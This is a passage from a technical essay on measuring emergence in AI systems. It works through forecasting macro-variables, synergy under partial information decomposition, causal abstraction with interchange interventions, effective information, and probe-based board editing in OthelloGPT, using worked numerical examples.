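| Overall success rate | 0 | 0.97 bits |
| Length of the task description | 1 | 0.90 bits |
| Share of early steps spent stuck | 1 | 0.74 bits |
| Recorded activations | 10,000 | 0.73 bits |
| Activations and share of early steps spent stuck | 10,001 | 0.72 bits |

The macro-variable beats the better simple baseline by 0.16 bits per task. This comparison matters because a macro-variable can look impressive merely by reflecting something obvious, such as task difficulty. Adding 10,000 activations improves the forecast by only 0.02 bits, so the macro-variable comes close to screening them off. However, the strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the micro-level forecast, and a model fitted with 10,000 inputs on a few hundred tasks may miss information that the activations contain.

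The researchers could set a target of 0.75 bits and compare the data, computing time and labour each method needs to reach it. These totals should include measuring the macro-variable. If people or another model have to read every transcript to decide when the agent is stuck, a forecast that uses one number per task may need more labour or computing time than it seems to.

Finally, researchers may try many macro-variables and report the best. With many candidates, some will fit the data by luck, and the number of possible groupings rises from 15 for four states to 115,975 for ten. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that this growth makes it impractical to search for lumpable groupings by checking the definition, even in moderately sized chains.

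Suppose researchers test 1,000 useless macro-variables, each equivalent to guessing the results of 100 fair coin tosses. Any one of them has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting 59 or more right, but about 44 of the 1,000 will, and the best will probably get around 66. To keep the chance of even one false success below 5 per cent, the researchers could divide the 5 per cent threshold by 1,000, which raises the pass mark to 70. They could also shuffle the outcomes, repeat the entire search many times and see how well the best variable does when there is nothing to find.

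Liu and Zhang recommend fixing the allowed coarse-grainings and any constraints on them before searching for the best one. They add that even the best candidate may not improve on the micro description. If there is enough data, the simplest approach is to choose the macro-variable on one set of tasks and test it once on another. The pass mark for that test is 59 out of 100, however many variables the researchers tried beforehand.

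## Synergy: information found only in the parts together

A macro-variable can forecast well even when any one of its parts would forecast equally well. If ten agents all hold the same opinion, their average opinion predicts the group's next vote, but so does the opinion of any single agent. To exclude such cases, Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes, meaning information that several parts give together but none gives alone.

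Riedl and Rosas are responding to loose use of the word "synergy." AI researchers apply it to interactions inside a network, to the advantage of pooling several agents, and to what people gain from working with a chatbot, which makes their claims hard to compare or dispute. The words "only if" make synergy necessary for emergence. It can hardly be sufficient, because a small network that detects "one or the other but not both" has a full bit of synergy between its inputs even though an engineer can write it by hand.

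### Dividing up the information

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces surprise about Y. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, describes how that information is spread over several sources. With two sources, X₁ and X₂, some of the information about Y may be unique to X₁ (Un₁), some unique to X₂ (Un₂), some redundant because both sources carry it (Red), and some synergistic (Syn). These amounts satisfy three equations:

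I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

Researchers can estimate the left-hand sides from data, but that leaves three equations for four unknowns, so they have to define one of the four separately. A common choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two individual amounts:

Red = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Learning that X₁ is 1 doesn't help someone predict Y, because X₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each source alone gives 0 bits of information about Y and both together give 1 bit, so the redundancy and the unique information are 0 and the synergy is 1 bit.

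Now suppose X₁, X₂ and Y are all copies of one fair coin flip. Each source alone gives 1 bit about Y, and both together give only 1 bit. The redundancy is therefore 1 bit, and the unique and synergistic information are 0.

| Target Y | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two fair bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same bit as X₁ and X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
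| Copy of X₁, with X₂ unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if both bits are 1 ("and") | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |

Redundancy makes a system robust because information survives the loss of one of two copies, but synergy is fragile because losing one input to an exclusive-or removes all the information about the result. Riedl and Rosas expect the same trade-off in neural networks and in teams of agents. They also infer that parts have to differ to produce synergy, because perfectly synchronised parts can only repeat one another.

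### Three tests of emergence

To test for emergence, Riedl and Rosas take the present states of the parts as the sources and the future of the system as the target. They describe three tests:

- Emergence capacity: for each pair of parts, compute the synergy that their present states have about their joint future state. A positive value means that the pair can support some emergent variable, and researchers often report the median over all pairs.
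- Unique-information criterion: choose a macro-variable V and check whether it carries information about the system's future that the individual parts do not. In symbols, Un(V now; parts later | parts now) > 0.
- Practical score: compute Ψ (psi), which compares how well V predicts itself with how well the separate parts predict it.

For n parts, the practical score is

Ψ(V) = I(V now; V later) − [I(part 1 now; V later) + … + I(part n now; V later)]

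For example, three bits could take new random values at every step, except that the number of 1s keeps its parity, staying odd if it was odd and even if it was even. If all starting states are equally likely, no single bit gives any information about what comes next. But the current parity predicts the next parity perfectly, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the system kept its parity only 90 per cent of the time, Ψ would be 0.53. Parity was useless for describing a gas because nothing in a gas preserves it.

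The capacity test gives zero for this system because even two of the three bits together carry no information about their own future. This is a limitation of looking only at pairs and one reason to use more than one test.

The unique-information criterion seems impossible to meet, because anyone who knows the state of every part already knows V. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) makes this a formal condition by requiring that V add no information once the complete micro state is known.

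"Unique to the whole" therefore has to mean unique compared with groups of parts up to a given size. Rosas and Mediano's team call V emergent of order k if it predicts something about the future that no group of k or fewer parts can predict. The parity of three bits is emergent of orders 1 and 2, but not of order 3, because all three bits together determine it. If only the first two bits had to preserve their parity and the third were random, that parity would be emergent of order 1 but not of order 2.

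They also prove that a system has some emergent variable of order k if and only if its parts have synergy of that order about their joint future. The capacity test for emergence therefore doesn't require naming a macro-variable first.

Rosas and colleagues call this "causal emergence", but with observational data "causal" means only that one thing helps to predict another. Their theory also includes "downward causation", which they illustrate with a system where the parity of all the bits sets the next value of one bit. An ordinary circuit could do this, so it involves no new influence on the parts. They say that their theory is unrelated to Chalmers's strong emergence because it concerns prediction, not whether anyone could deduce the macro behaviour.

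In one demonstration, pairs of moving or stable patterns, such as gliders, started out facing each other on a 15-by-15 board in the Game of Life, and the rules ran for 1,000 steps. The macro-variable recorded which types of pattern were on the board. Its Ψ was 0.58, so the types present at the start gave more information about the types present at the end than the 225 cells did individually, even with the cells' contributions added up.

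### Where synergy and coarse-graining disagree

In a system of n bits, one fair coin flip sets every bit to the same value, which never changes. The macro-variable V is the average of the bits, so it is also fixed at 0 or 1. V is an ideal coarse-graining because both routes in the commuting diagram give exactly the same result and one number replaces n. But each bit also predicts V perfectly, so Ψ = 1 − n, or −9 for ten bits.

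A negative Ψ doesn't rule out emergence, because the score subtracts shared information once for every part that carries it. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding the excess back. Its simplest correction adds n − 1 times the information that all the parts share. For the copies, this adds n − 1 bits and raises Ψ from 1 − n to 0. The copies still have no synergy, so the two approaches do disagree here.

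In other cases, the disagreement comes from the score. Suppose the sealed litre of air is perfectly insulated and equally likely to be at 300 or 330 kelvin. Its temperature now gives 1 bit of information about its temperature later. The speed of a single molecule gives only about 0.0025 bits, because the two temperatures produce very similar ranges of speeds. But across 2.5 × 10²² molecules, these amounts add up to about 6 × 10¹⁹ bits, so Ψ is about −6 × 10¹⁹. With the simplest correction and MMI as the measure of redundancy, Ψ becomes 0.9975. By this measure, almost all of the information about temperature is synergistic, because each molecule alone provides very little of it.

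Sas and colleagues found similar reversals in moving groups. They simulated ten birds with no tendency to avoid one another, and the flock circled rigidly. The correction raised the Ψ of the flock's centre of mass from −1.39 to 0.66. For six schools of ten real fish, it raised the average Ψ from −0.01 to 0.98. The rigid flock scored lower than a looser, more lifelike one on the original measure, but higher with the full correction.

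Positive scores can also mislead. Suppose ten quantities drift independently, and each follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value. Their current total gives 1.20 bits of information about their next total. Each quantity alone gives 0.061 bits, because the other nine obscure its contribution, so Ψ = 1.20 − 0.61 = 0.59 even though none of the ten influences the others. Sas and colleagues also got a positive score, 0.34, for simulated birds that avoided one another so strongly that their movement was almost random. Riedl and Rosas accept that synergy in behaviour does not establish that an interaction produced it. They tell researchers to rule out explanations such as shared cues and slow drift by comparing the result with suitably shuffled data.

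The result can also change as a group reaches agreement. Suppose three agents start with independent random votes and then all adopt the majority view. The initial majority gives 1 bit of information about the next majority, while each vote alone gives 0.19 bits, so Ψ = 1 − 0.57 = 0.43. From then on the agents are identical and Ψ is −2. By the synergy criterion, the group's opinion was emergent while the agents were reaching agreement but not afterwards.

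Synergy is too strict as a general requirement for emergence. In perfectly magnetised iron, the direction of any one atom gives the direction of the whole piece, so there is no synergy, yet magnetisation is the textbook example of an order parameter. The working definition therefore doesn't require synergy, but measuring it is still worthwhile because it shows whether a forecaster could watch one part instead of the whole system.

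### A synergistic core in language models

The most detailed application of PID to language models is *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026). In most of the models studied, the parts were attention heads, which each draw information from earlier tokens. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, the parts were "experts", subnetworks that the model uses only some of for each token.

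The team gave the models prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and had them generate 100 tokens for each. For every token, they recorded the overall size of each head's or expert's output as a single number. They then calculated the synergy and redundancy of every pair over time, averaged the results for each head, and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

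Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those near the input and output were mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and among DeepSeek's experts. In Pythia-1B, whose developers released copies from many stages of training, the pattern was absent at the start and formed gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare it with the human brain, where earlier work found synergy concentrated in regions far from those that handle sensation and movement.

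They then switched off heads in order, starting with the most synergistic, and this changed the next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. In another experiment, they added random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell substantially more than when they added noise to random heads, and noise in redundant heads had the smallest effect.

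The team also tried to improve the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by retraining only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, retraining the synergistic half worked best. It beat retraining a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and the redundant half by 5.0, with five runs of each kind. With supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference.

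These experiments provide much better evidence than a correlation between synergy and ability would. However, the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, and the comparison groups were random or redundant heads. Damage to the middle layers might be especially harmful for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would help separate the two explanations.

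Some earlier studies found that removing middle layers reduced performance only slightly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those studies used tasks that did not require the model to combine much information. That would explain the conflict, but a direct test would have to damage the same heads and compare the effect on tasks that require combining information with the effect on tasks that do not.

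The measurements also fall short of Riedl and Rosas's criterion, which concerns information about task-relevant outcomes. The core study measured information about the heads' own future activity, and only the damage and retraining experiments connect that activity to a task. The study also reduced each head's output to its size, ignored the layers that many researchers think store facts, and looked only at pairs of heads.

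### People working with AI

Riedl and Rosas also apply their criterion to people who use chatbots. The data come from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025), a study of 667 people solving reasoning problems with and without AI. Riedl and Weidmann report that OpenAI's GPT-4o raised scores by 29 percentage points and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised them by 23. They also estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with AI, adjusting for question difficulty, and found that the two abilities were distinct.

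An improvement of 29 points could come from people copying the AI's answers, without any synergy. Riedl and Rosas therefore try to rule out the three components other than synergy in the information that a person and an AI jointly have about the outcome.

The study uses questions the AI could not solve alone to rule out information unique to the AI. People still did better on these with its help, by 0.80 on the statistical model's scale (interval 0.59 to 1.01). People who gained more on the questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on those it couldn't (correlation 0.80), a pattern that copying would not produce.

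Redundancy under MMI cannot exceed the information the less informative partner provides, so it should be close to zero on questions that people rarely solve alone. People went from a wrong answer alone to a right one with AI on 17 to 19 per cent of the easiest questions and 31 to 38 per cent of the hardest. Part of this rise may simply be because people start with more wrong answers on hard questions.

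The remaining possibility is that people already had the knowledge. Riedl and Rosas reply that some improvement occurred on questions that neither partner could solve alone. They also count it as synergy if the AI only reminded people of something they knew, because that information did not appear in the answers people gave alone. They do so because they measure a person's contribution by solo answers, but as a result their measure does not distinguish a good reminder from a joint discovery.

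The weakest step is the claim that the AI contributes almost no information on questions it fails. A chatbot might set up the right equation but make a mistake in the last line. A person who corrects the mistake then gets the right answer mostly from the AI. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the abilities in the statistical model are not amounts of information, but add that the original study also estimated a PID directly and found positive synergy.

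They find further support in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think. It predicted how well people did with AI, but not how well they did alone. At a theory-of-mind score of zero, the estimated benefit of AI was −0.07, but the interval around that estimate runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so the data are also compatible with a large benefit.

Other researchers use "human-AI synergy" to mean that the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) uses the term this way and reports such a gain, of about half a standard deviation, in cases where the person alone was better than the AI alone. By a similar standard, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) finds synergy in only three of seven medical studies. Neither result measures synergy in the PID sense. Riedl and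 Weidmann's 29-point gain is relative to people working alone, so it doesn't establish that the pairs beat GPT-4o.

### Choosing the parts, the measure and the method

The amount of synergy depends on what counts as a part. For example, two bits, X₁ and X₂, can change at random while their exclusive-or, Z, stays the same. If the parts are X₁ and X₂, they have 1 bit of synergy about their future. But X₁ and Z describe the system just as completely, and if they are the parts, there is no synergy, because the current value of Z is enough to predict its future value.

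The same problem arises inside a network. A persona direction combines thousands of activations, but a researcher can describe the layer equally well with coordinates in which that direction is one axis. The persona would then be a single part, and a variable that one part fully determines cannot be emergent under the definition.

Rosas and colleagues accepted in 2020 that emergence is always relative to "a given microscopic partition". Riedl and Rosas also say that the theory does not specify the parts, the target, the time interval or the measure of redundancy. They want researchers to justify these choices on theoretical grounds and check whether the result holds under other choices. Their example is that the synergistic core appears whether the parts are heads or experts. This is encouraging, but the heads and experts belonged to different models, so it doesn't show that two ways of dividing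 the same model give the same result.

Riedl and Rosas present their criterion as having an advantage over the 2022 definition of emergent abilities because it does not depend on how researchers score performance. But it does depend on how researchers divide the system into parts, and that choice can also determine the result.

The result also depends on the redundancy measure. For example, suppose two independent coins lie in separate drawers, each permanently showing heads or tails. Each coin gives 1 bit of information about their joint future, and together they give 2. MMI counts the two separate bits as 1 bit of shared information, so the equations require 1 bit of synergy, and the capacity test would find emergence even though the coins are unrelated.

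Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that MMI can give a positive redundancy for unrelated sources. They say it is standard for variables that follow bell curves, but may give only an upper limit on redundancy elsewhere. The equations imply that the synergy calculated from it is then an upper limit too. They mention an alternative that measures how much someone can reveal about Y without revealing anything about either source alone. In the "and" example, revealing only whether the two bits differ meets this condition and gives a synergy of 0.31 bits, compared with 0.50 under MMI.

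No measure is best for every purpose, because some of the properties researchers want are incompatible. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend first testing the method on simple systems with known answers, including one like the coins, and repeating the analysis with a measure of a different type. Not every second measure is a useful check. Riedl's experiment with groups of number-guessing agents checked MMI against an older measure, I_min, but both find 1 bit of synergy in the coins.

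The other obstacle is computation, because the number of components of information grows rapidly with the number of sources. Two sources have 4 components, three have 18, four have 166, five have 7,579 and six have almost 8 million. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable from six sources onward. Researchers can study only small groups of parts, as the core study did, or calculate a summary such as the O-information, which measures the balance between redundancy and synergy. However, a balance near zero could mean that a system has little of either or a lot of both.

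Riedl and Rosas see PID mainly as a way to work out what simpler measures capture and what they mix together, and they do not want every researcher to compute a full PID. Even the simpler calculations need a lot of data, because estimates of mutual information from small samples tend to be too high. Synergy is calculated by subtracting several such estimates, so their errors can add up to apparent synergy where none exists.

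## Interventional leverage: when setting a macro-variable changes behaviour

Researchers can measure prediction and synergy just by watching a system run. An engineer who wants to change the system's behaviour also needs to know what happens when she sets a macro-variable to a new value, because a variable can predict an outcome well without giving her any control over it.

### Prediction without causation

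For the coding agent in the earlier examples, time spent stuck early in a task was a good predictor of failure. Suppose that getting stuck has no effect on whether the agent finishes, and that both depend on how hard the task is:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Agent gets stuck early | 10 | 80 |
| Chance of finishing, stuck or not | 90% | 30% |

The agent finishes 33 of the 90 tasks on which it gets stuck (37 per cent) and 87 of the other 110 (79 per cent). An engineer who sees these figures adds a rule that interrupts the agent whenever it repeats itself, so that it never gets stuck. The hard tasks are still hard, so the agent still finishes 120 of the 200 tasks (60 per cent).

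Researchers write do(X = x) for setting X to x rather than observing that X = x. Here the probability of finishing is 0.79 given "not stuck" but 0.60 given do(not stuck).

The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) bases an account of causation on this contrast. On his view, known as interventionism, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in at least some circumstances. The intervention must affect Y only through X and must not be correlated with other causes of Y. If the engineer tried her rule only on easy tasks, she would see a 90 per cent success rate and might wrongly credit the rule. She can avoid this by choosing at random which tasks to run with the rule.

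Interventionism suits the study of emergence because the variable being changed can be at any level. Heating a sealed gas changes its pressure, so temperature counts as a cause of the pressure even though nobody set the velocity of any particular molecule.

### One setting, many micro states

The effect of setting a macro-variable can be ambiguous because there are usually many ways to set it. A standard example in the literature on causation is total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds that doctors have long associated with opposite effects on heart disease. The effect of raising total cholesterol by 10 per cent depends on which kind is raised. Similarly, an experimenter can reduce the error of a group of agents by correcting different members, and the group may react differently depending on which members are corrected.

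The coding agent's four activities show when the choice of activity within a group matters, assuming the transition probabilities stay the same when someone puts the agent into an activity. Setting the agent to "running commands" is ambiguous, because the chance of another command at the next step is 0.6 if the engineer has it run tests and 0.8 if she has it repeat a failed command. Setting it to "progressing" is unambiguous, because that grouping is lumpable, so it makes no difference whether she starts the agent on editing or on testing.

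*A Law of Emergence* (Chen, 2025) handles the ambiguity by defining a macro intervention as one that spreads probability as evenly as possible over the micro states that fit the chosen macro state. For "running commands", this gives a chance of 0.7, the average of 0.6 and 0.8, but an engineer who issues an actual command will face a chance of 0.6 or 0.8. An even spread is more reasonable for a gas, because a heater leaves the individual velocities to chance.

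### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a stricter requirement. It extends the commuting diagram from undisturbed systems to systems that someone has interfered with. Intervening on the micro system and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining and then making the corresponding intervention on the macro model. If Φ is the coarse-graining and ω matches micro interventions to macro ones,

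Φ(result of micro intervention i) = result of macro intervention ω(i)

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) restates Beckers and Halpern's 2019 definition. Every macro state must correspond to at least one micro state, and the interventions allowed at the two levels must match. A micro intervention matches a macro intervention only if coarse-graining the micro states it leaves possible gives exactly the macro states that the macro intervention leaves possible. In the strong version, every intervention on the macro model must have a counterpart in the micro system.

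In interpretability research, which studies how networks work internally, the micro system is a neural network and the macro model is a short algorithm that researchers suspect the network carries out. Beckers and Halpern's "constructive" version requires each variable in the algorithm to have a separate set of neurons. This is often too strict, because networks tend to spread information over many neurons that each serve several purposes. Geiger and colleagues therefore let researchers first translate a layer into new coordinates with a reversible function, then look for the variables there. Sutter and colleagues call this function an alignment map.

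### An interchange intervention, step by step

The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, which transplants part of a network's internal state from one run into another. Take an invented network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its two hidden units compute

h₁ = x + y + 3z

h₂ = x + y − z

and its output is (h₁ + h₂) ÷ 2, which equals x + y + z. The hypothesis is that it first works out S = x + y and then adds z. The alignment map recovers S as (h₁ + 3h₂) ÷ 4 and z as (h₁ − h₂) ÷ 4.

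1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The hidden units are 12 and 0, and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (5, 4, 2). The hidden units are 15 and 7, and the output is 11.
3. Translate both hidden states. The base has S = 3 and z = 3, and the source has S = 9 and z = 2.
4. Put the source's S into the base run and keep the base's z, so S = 9 and z = 3. Translating back gives hidden units of 18 and 6.
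5. Let the network finish from there. Its output is (18 + 6) ÷ 2 = 12.
6. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the two agree.

Copying only one hidden unit would have failed, because neither unit holds S by itself. Copying the source's h₁ gives an output of 7.5, and copying its h₂ gives 9.5.

The experiment can also count against a hypothesis, such as that the network adds y and z first and then x. If that were true, swapping in the source's y + z should give 1 + 6 = 7, and doing the same with the source (4, 5, 2) should give 1 + 7 = 8. But both sources produce the same hidden state, since the hidden units retain only x + y and z, so no alignment map could produce both results.

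Researchers repeat this swap for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. In a real network they don't know the alignment map in advance, so they train it with a method called distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map to make the answers match on as many swaps as possible. They then measure accuracy on new swaps.

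### When any network fits any algorithm

Training the map creates a problem. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The network must not lose any information about its input along the way, and each possible answer must be reachable from some hidden state in every layer. The inputs must be countable, as texts are, and the network must be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. The proof concerns swaps between actual inputs, the kind of test researchers run in practice.

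The theorem holds because a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. If each hidden state still identifies its input, the map can assign each combination of base and source to a hidden state from which the rest of the network happens to produce the algorithm's answer. The adding network fell outside the theorem only because its hidden units had lost the difference between x and y.

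Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Kristi is the giver, the model should name Juana. The proposed algorithm's one inner variable records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched the models on every swap, even when the models' weights were random. Models with random weights can't do the task, and the two smallest models couldn't do it even after full training, so the map must have supplied much of what the test was supposed to find in the network.

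There are several ways to restrict the map, none of them fully satisfactory:

- **Linear maps.** For the largest Pythia model, a linear map came close to a perfect match only after training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own skill. But a linear map will miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. It also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task too.
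- **A penalty for complexity.** Researchers could report how complicated a map has to be to reach a given accuracy. As training went on, simpler maps became good enough. However, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much accuracy should justify how much complexity, and an older debate about reading information out of networks never settled the same question.
- **New cases.** When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, the learned map failed. This is a useful check, although in other experiments the maps did work on unseen data.

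Sutter and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, and it is one for anyone who wants to discover an unknown algorithm. It is less serious for an engineer who only wants control. She can fix a simple way of setting the variable, write down what should happen, and test it on new cases. She can also repeat the procedure on an untrained network. If it works equally well there, the result comes from the procedure rather than from anything the network learned in training.

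### Effective information

Causal abstraction requires only that the two levels agree. In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two co-authors proposed a theory of "causal emergence", on which the macro level can be the stronger one. It relies on a quantity called effective information. As Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, describes it, one sets the system to each of its states with equal probability and calculates the mutual information between the state one set and the state that follows:

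EI = surprise about the next state − average surprise once we know which state was set

Setting a system's state can reveal causes that observation hides. *I Figured Out How to Engineer Emergence* (2025), a post in Hoel's newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, describes a system that has settled in state 6 and stays there. An observer would think that only state 6 leads to state 6. Setting the system to state 5 shows that state 5 also leads to state 6.

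A four-state chain illustrates causal emergence. From states 1, 2 and 3, the system moves to 1, 2 or 3 with probability ⅓ each. State 4 always stays put. If each state is set with probability ¼, each is also equally likely to come next, so the surprise about the next state is 2 bits. After setting 1, 2 or 3, the remaining surprise is log₂(3) = 1.58 bits, and after setting 4 it is zero. The average is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, which gives

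micro EI = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 into a macro state, A, and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B to B. If we set A and B with probability ½ each, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the setting removes all of it, so the macro EI is 1 bit. By this measure, the macro description has 0.19 bits more causal strength than the micro description.

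But the two calculations used different interventions. The experimenter set state 4 a quarter of the time at the micro level and half the time at the macro level. If she instead sets micro states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities ⅙, ⅙, ⅙ and ½, the average surprise about the next state is 1.79 bits. Once the current state is known, an average of ½ × 1.58 = 0.79 bits remains, so the micro EI is also 1 bit.

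| How often state 4 is set | Micro EI | Macro EI |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The levels give the same result whenever the interventions on them match. In this chain, the apparent gain comes entirely from changing how often the experimenter sets each state.

Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022) make a similar criticism in *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory*. They attribute the theory's problems partly to its use of an even distribution of interventions that doesn't come from the system under study. They also object that the theory's averaging allows macro-variables with ambiguous settings, as "running commands" was for the coding agent. The four-state chain avoids this second problem because states 1, 2 and 3 have identical effects. Joe Dewhurst (2021) argues that effective information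 supports at most epistemic causal emergence. He says macro interventions may be more informative for us, but this doesn't give the macro level causal powers of its own.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel acknowledges that critics have attacked the even distribution, and he agrees that a theory of causal emergence shouldn't depend on it. His new theory can show a gain without it, but he still recommends it because, he argues, each level needs its own set of possible interventions. Otherwise, anyone measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would have to account for the number of atoms in each.

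The theory scores each level for determinism, which is high when a cause leaves little doubt about its effect, and specificity, which is high when different causes have different effects. For a level with n states,

determinism = 1 − (average surprise once we know the setting) ÷ log₂(n)

specificity = (surprise about the next state) ÷ log₂(n)

and the score is determinism + specificity − 1. With even settings, the micro level of the four-state chain scores 0.41 + 1 − 1 = 0.41, while the macro level scores 1. If state 4 is set half the time at both levels, the micro score is 0.60 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.50 and the macro score is still 1. So the gain does survive when the interventions match, and Hoel reports the same for an eight-state system with the distributions that an observer would see.

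It's less clear what has been gained. The score is effective information divided by log₂(n), where n is the number of states. With matched interventions, both levels transmit 1 bit, and the macro level scores twice as high because it has two states instead of four. Hoel also defines a version based on sufficiency and necessity, without that division, but part of its gain arises because the effect is specified less precisely. Setting the system to state 2 produces state 2 only a third of the time, but it guarantees A, just as setting the system to A does.

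Hoel's better argument is about necessity. The position of every particle in a room would predict that a thermostat reads 20 °C, but countless other arrangements would produce the same reading, so the reading required that temperature but not that exact arrangement. This is a good reason to cite temperature in an explanation and to give an engineer a dial for it, but it does not show that the dial can do anything that a sufficiently detailed adjustment of the particles couldn't.

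Hoel accepts that causal emergence disappears if every micro state has a single certain effect that no other state shares. A network that computes its output deterministically could therefore show causal emergence only because many internal states lead to the same result. The intervention test in the working definition doesn't require a macro-variable to outperform the micro description.

### Reading the board in OthelloGPT

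OthelloGPT is a good test case because researchers know exactly what the macro-variable should be. Two players play Othello on a board of 64 squares. Each move must place a disc so that it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole position.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, such as "E3", with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. The trained network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any of the games that began with it. Its error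 rate was only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers used probes to find out whether the network tracked the position. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. Nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent on a network with random weights.

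Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than the disc's colour, which the earlier linear probes had been trained to detect. Black discs switch between "mine" and "yours" every turn, so no fixed direction in the activations can represent black. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

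This is a warning to choose variables carefully, because the same information had looked very hard to decode under a slightly different description. But a probe only tests prediction, so the network might carry a record of the board that has no influence on its moves.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested this by changing the record. They gave the network part of a game, picked a disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If ten moves were legal, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out.

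They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers. In one example, they edited a single layer and the next layer restored the original colour, presumably because it still had access to unedited information about the game. Further edits in later layers then persisted.

Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with simple addition. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction. In another test, they subtracted a direction that marks discs as having just changed colour.

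| Edit | Average errors if the predictions don't change | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: the same, on boards that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: undo a "just changed colour" mark | 1.69 | 0.49 |

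Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also pushes out a legal one, so an average of 0.10 errors per edit means one wrong move in every twenty edits. Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reported near-perfect edits.

These results are strong evidence of interventional leverage, because the edits made the network predict the particular set of moves that are legal on the new board. An edit that merely disrupted the network would have produced bad predictions. The boards that legal play can't reach are especially informative because they could not have appeared in its training data.

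The experiments also largely avoid the problem identified by Sutter and colleagues, who trained their alignment maps on the same outcomes that the test measured. The OthelloGPT probes were trained only to predict the board state, not to make the edited network choose the right moves. Nanda and colleagues' edits are also linear, which leaves little room for them to act as a lookup table.

### The "bag of heuristics" objection

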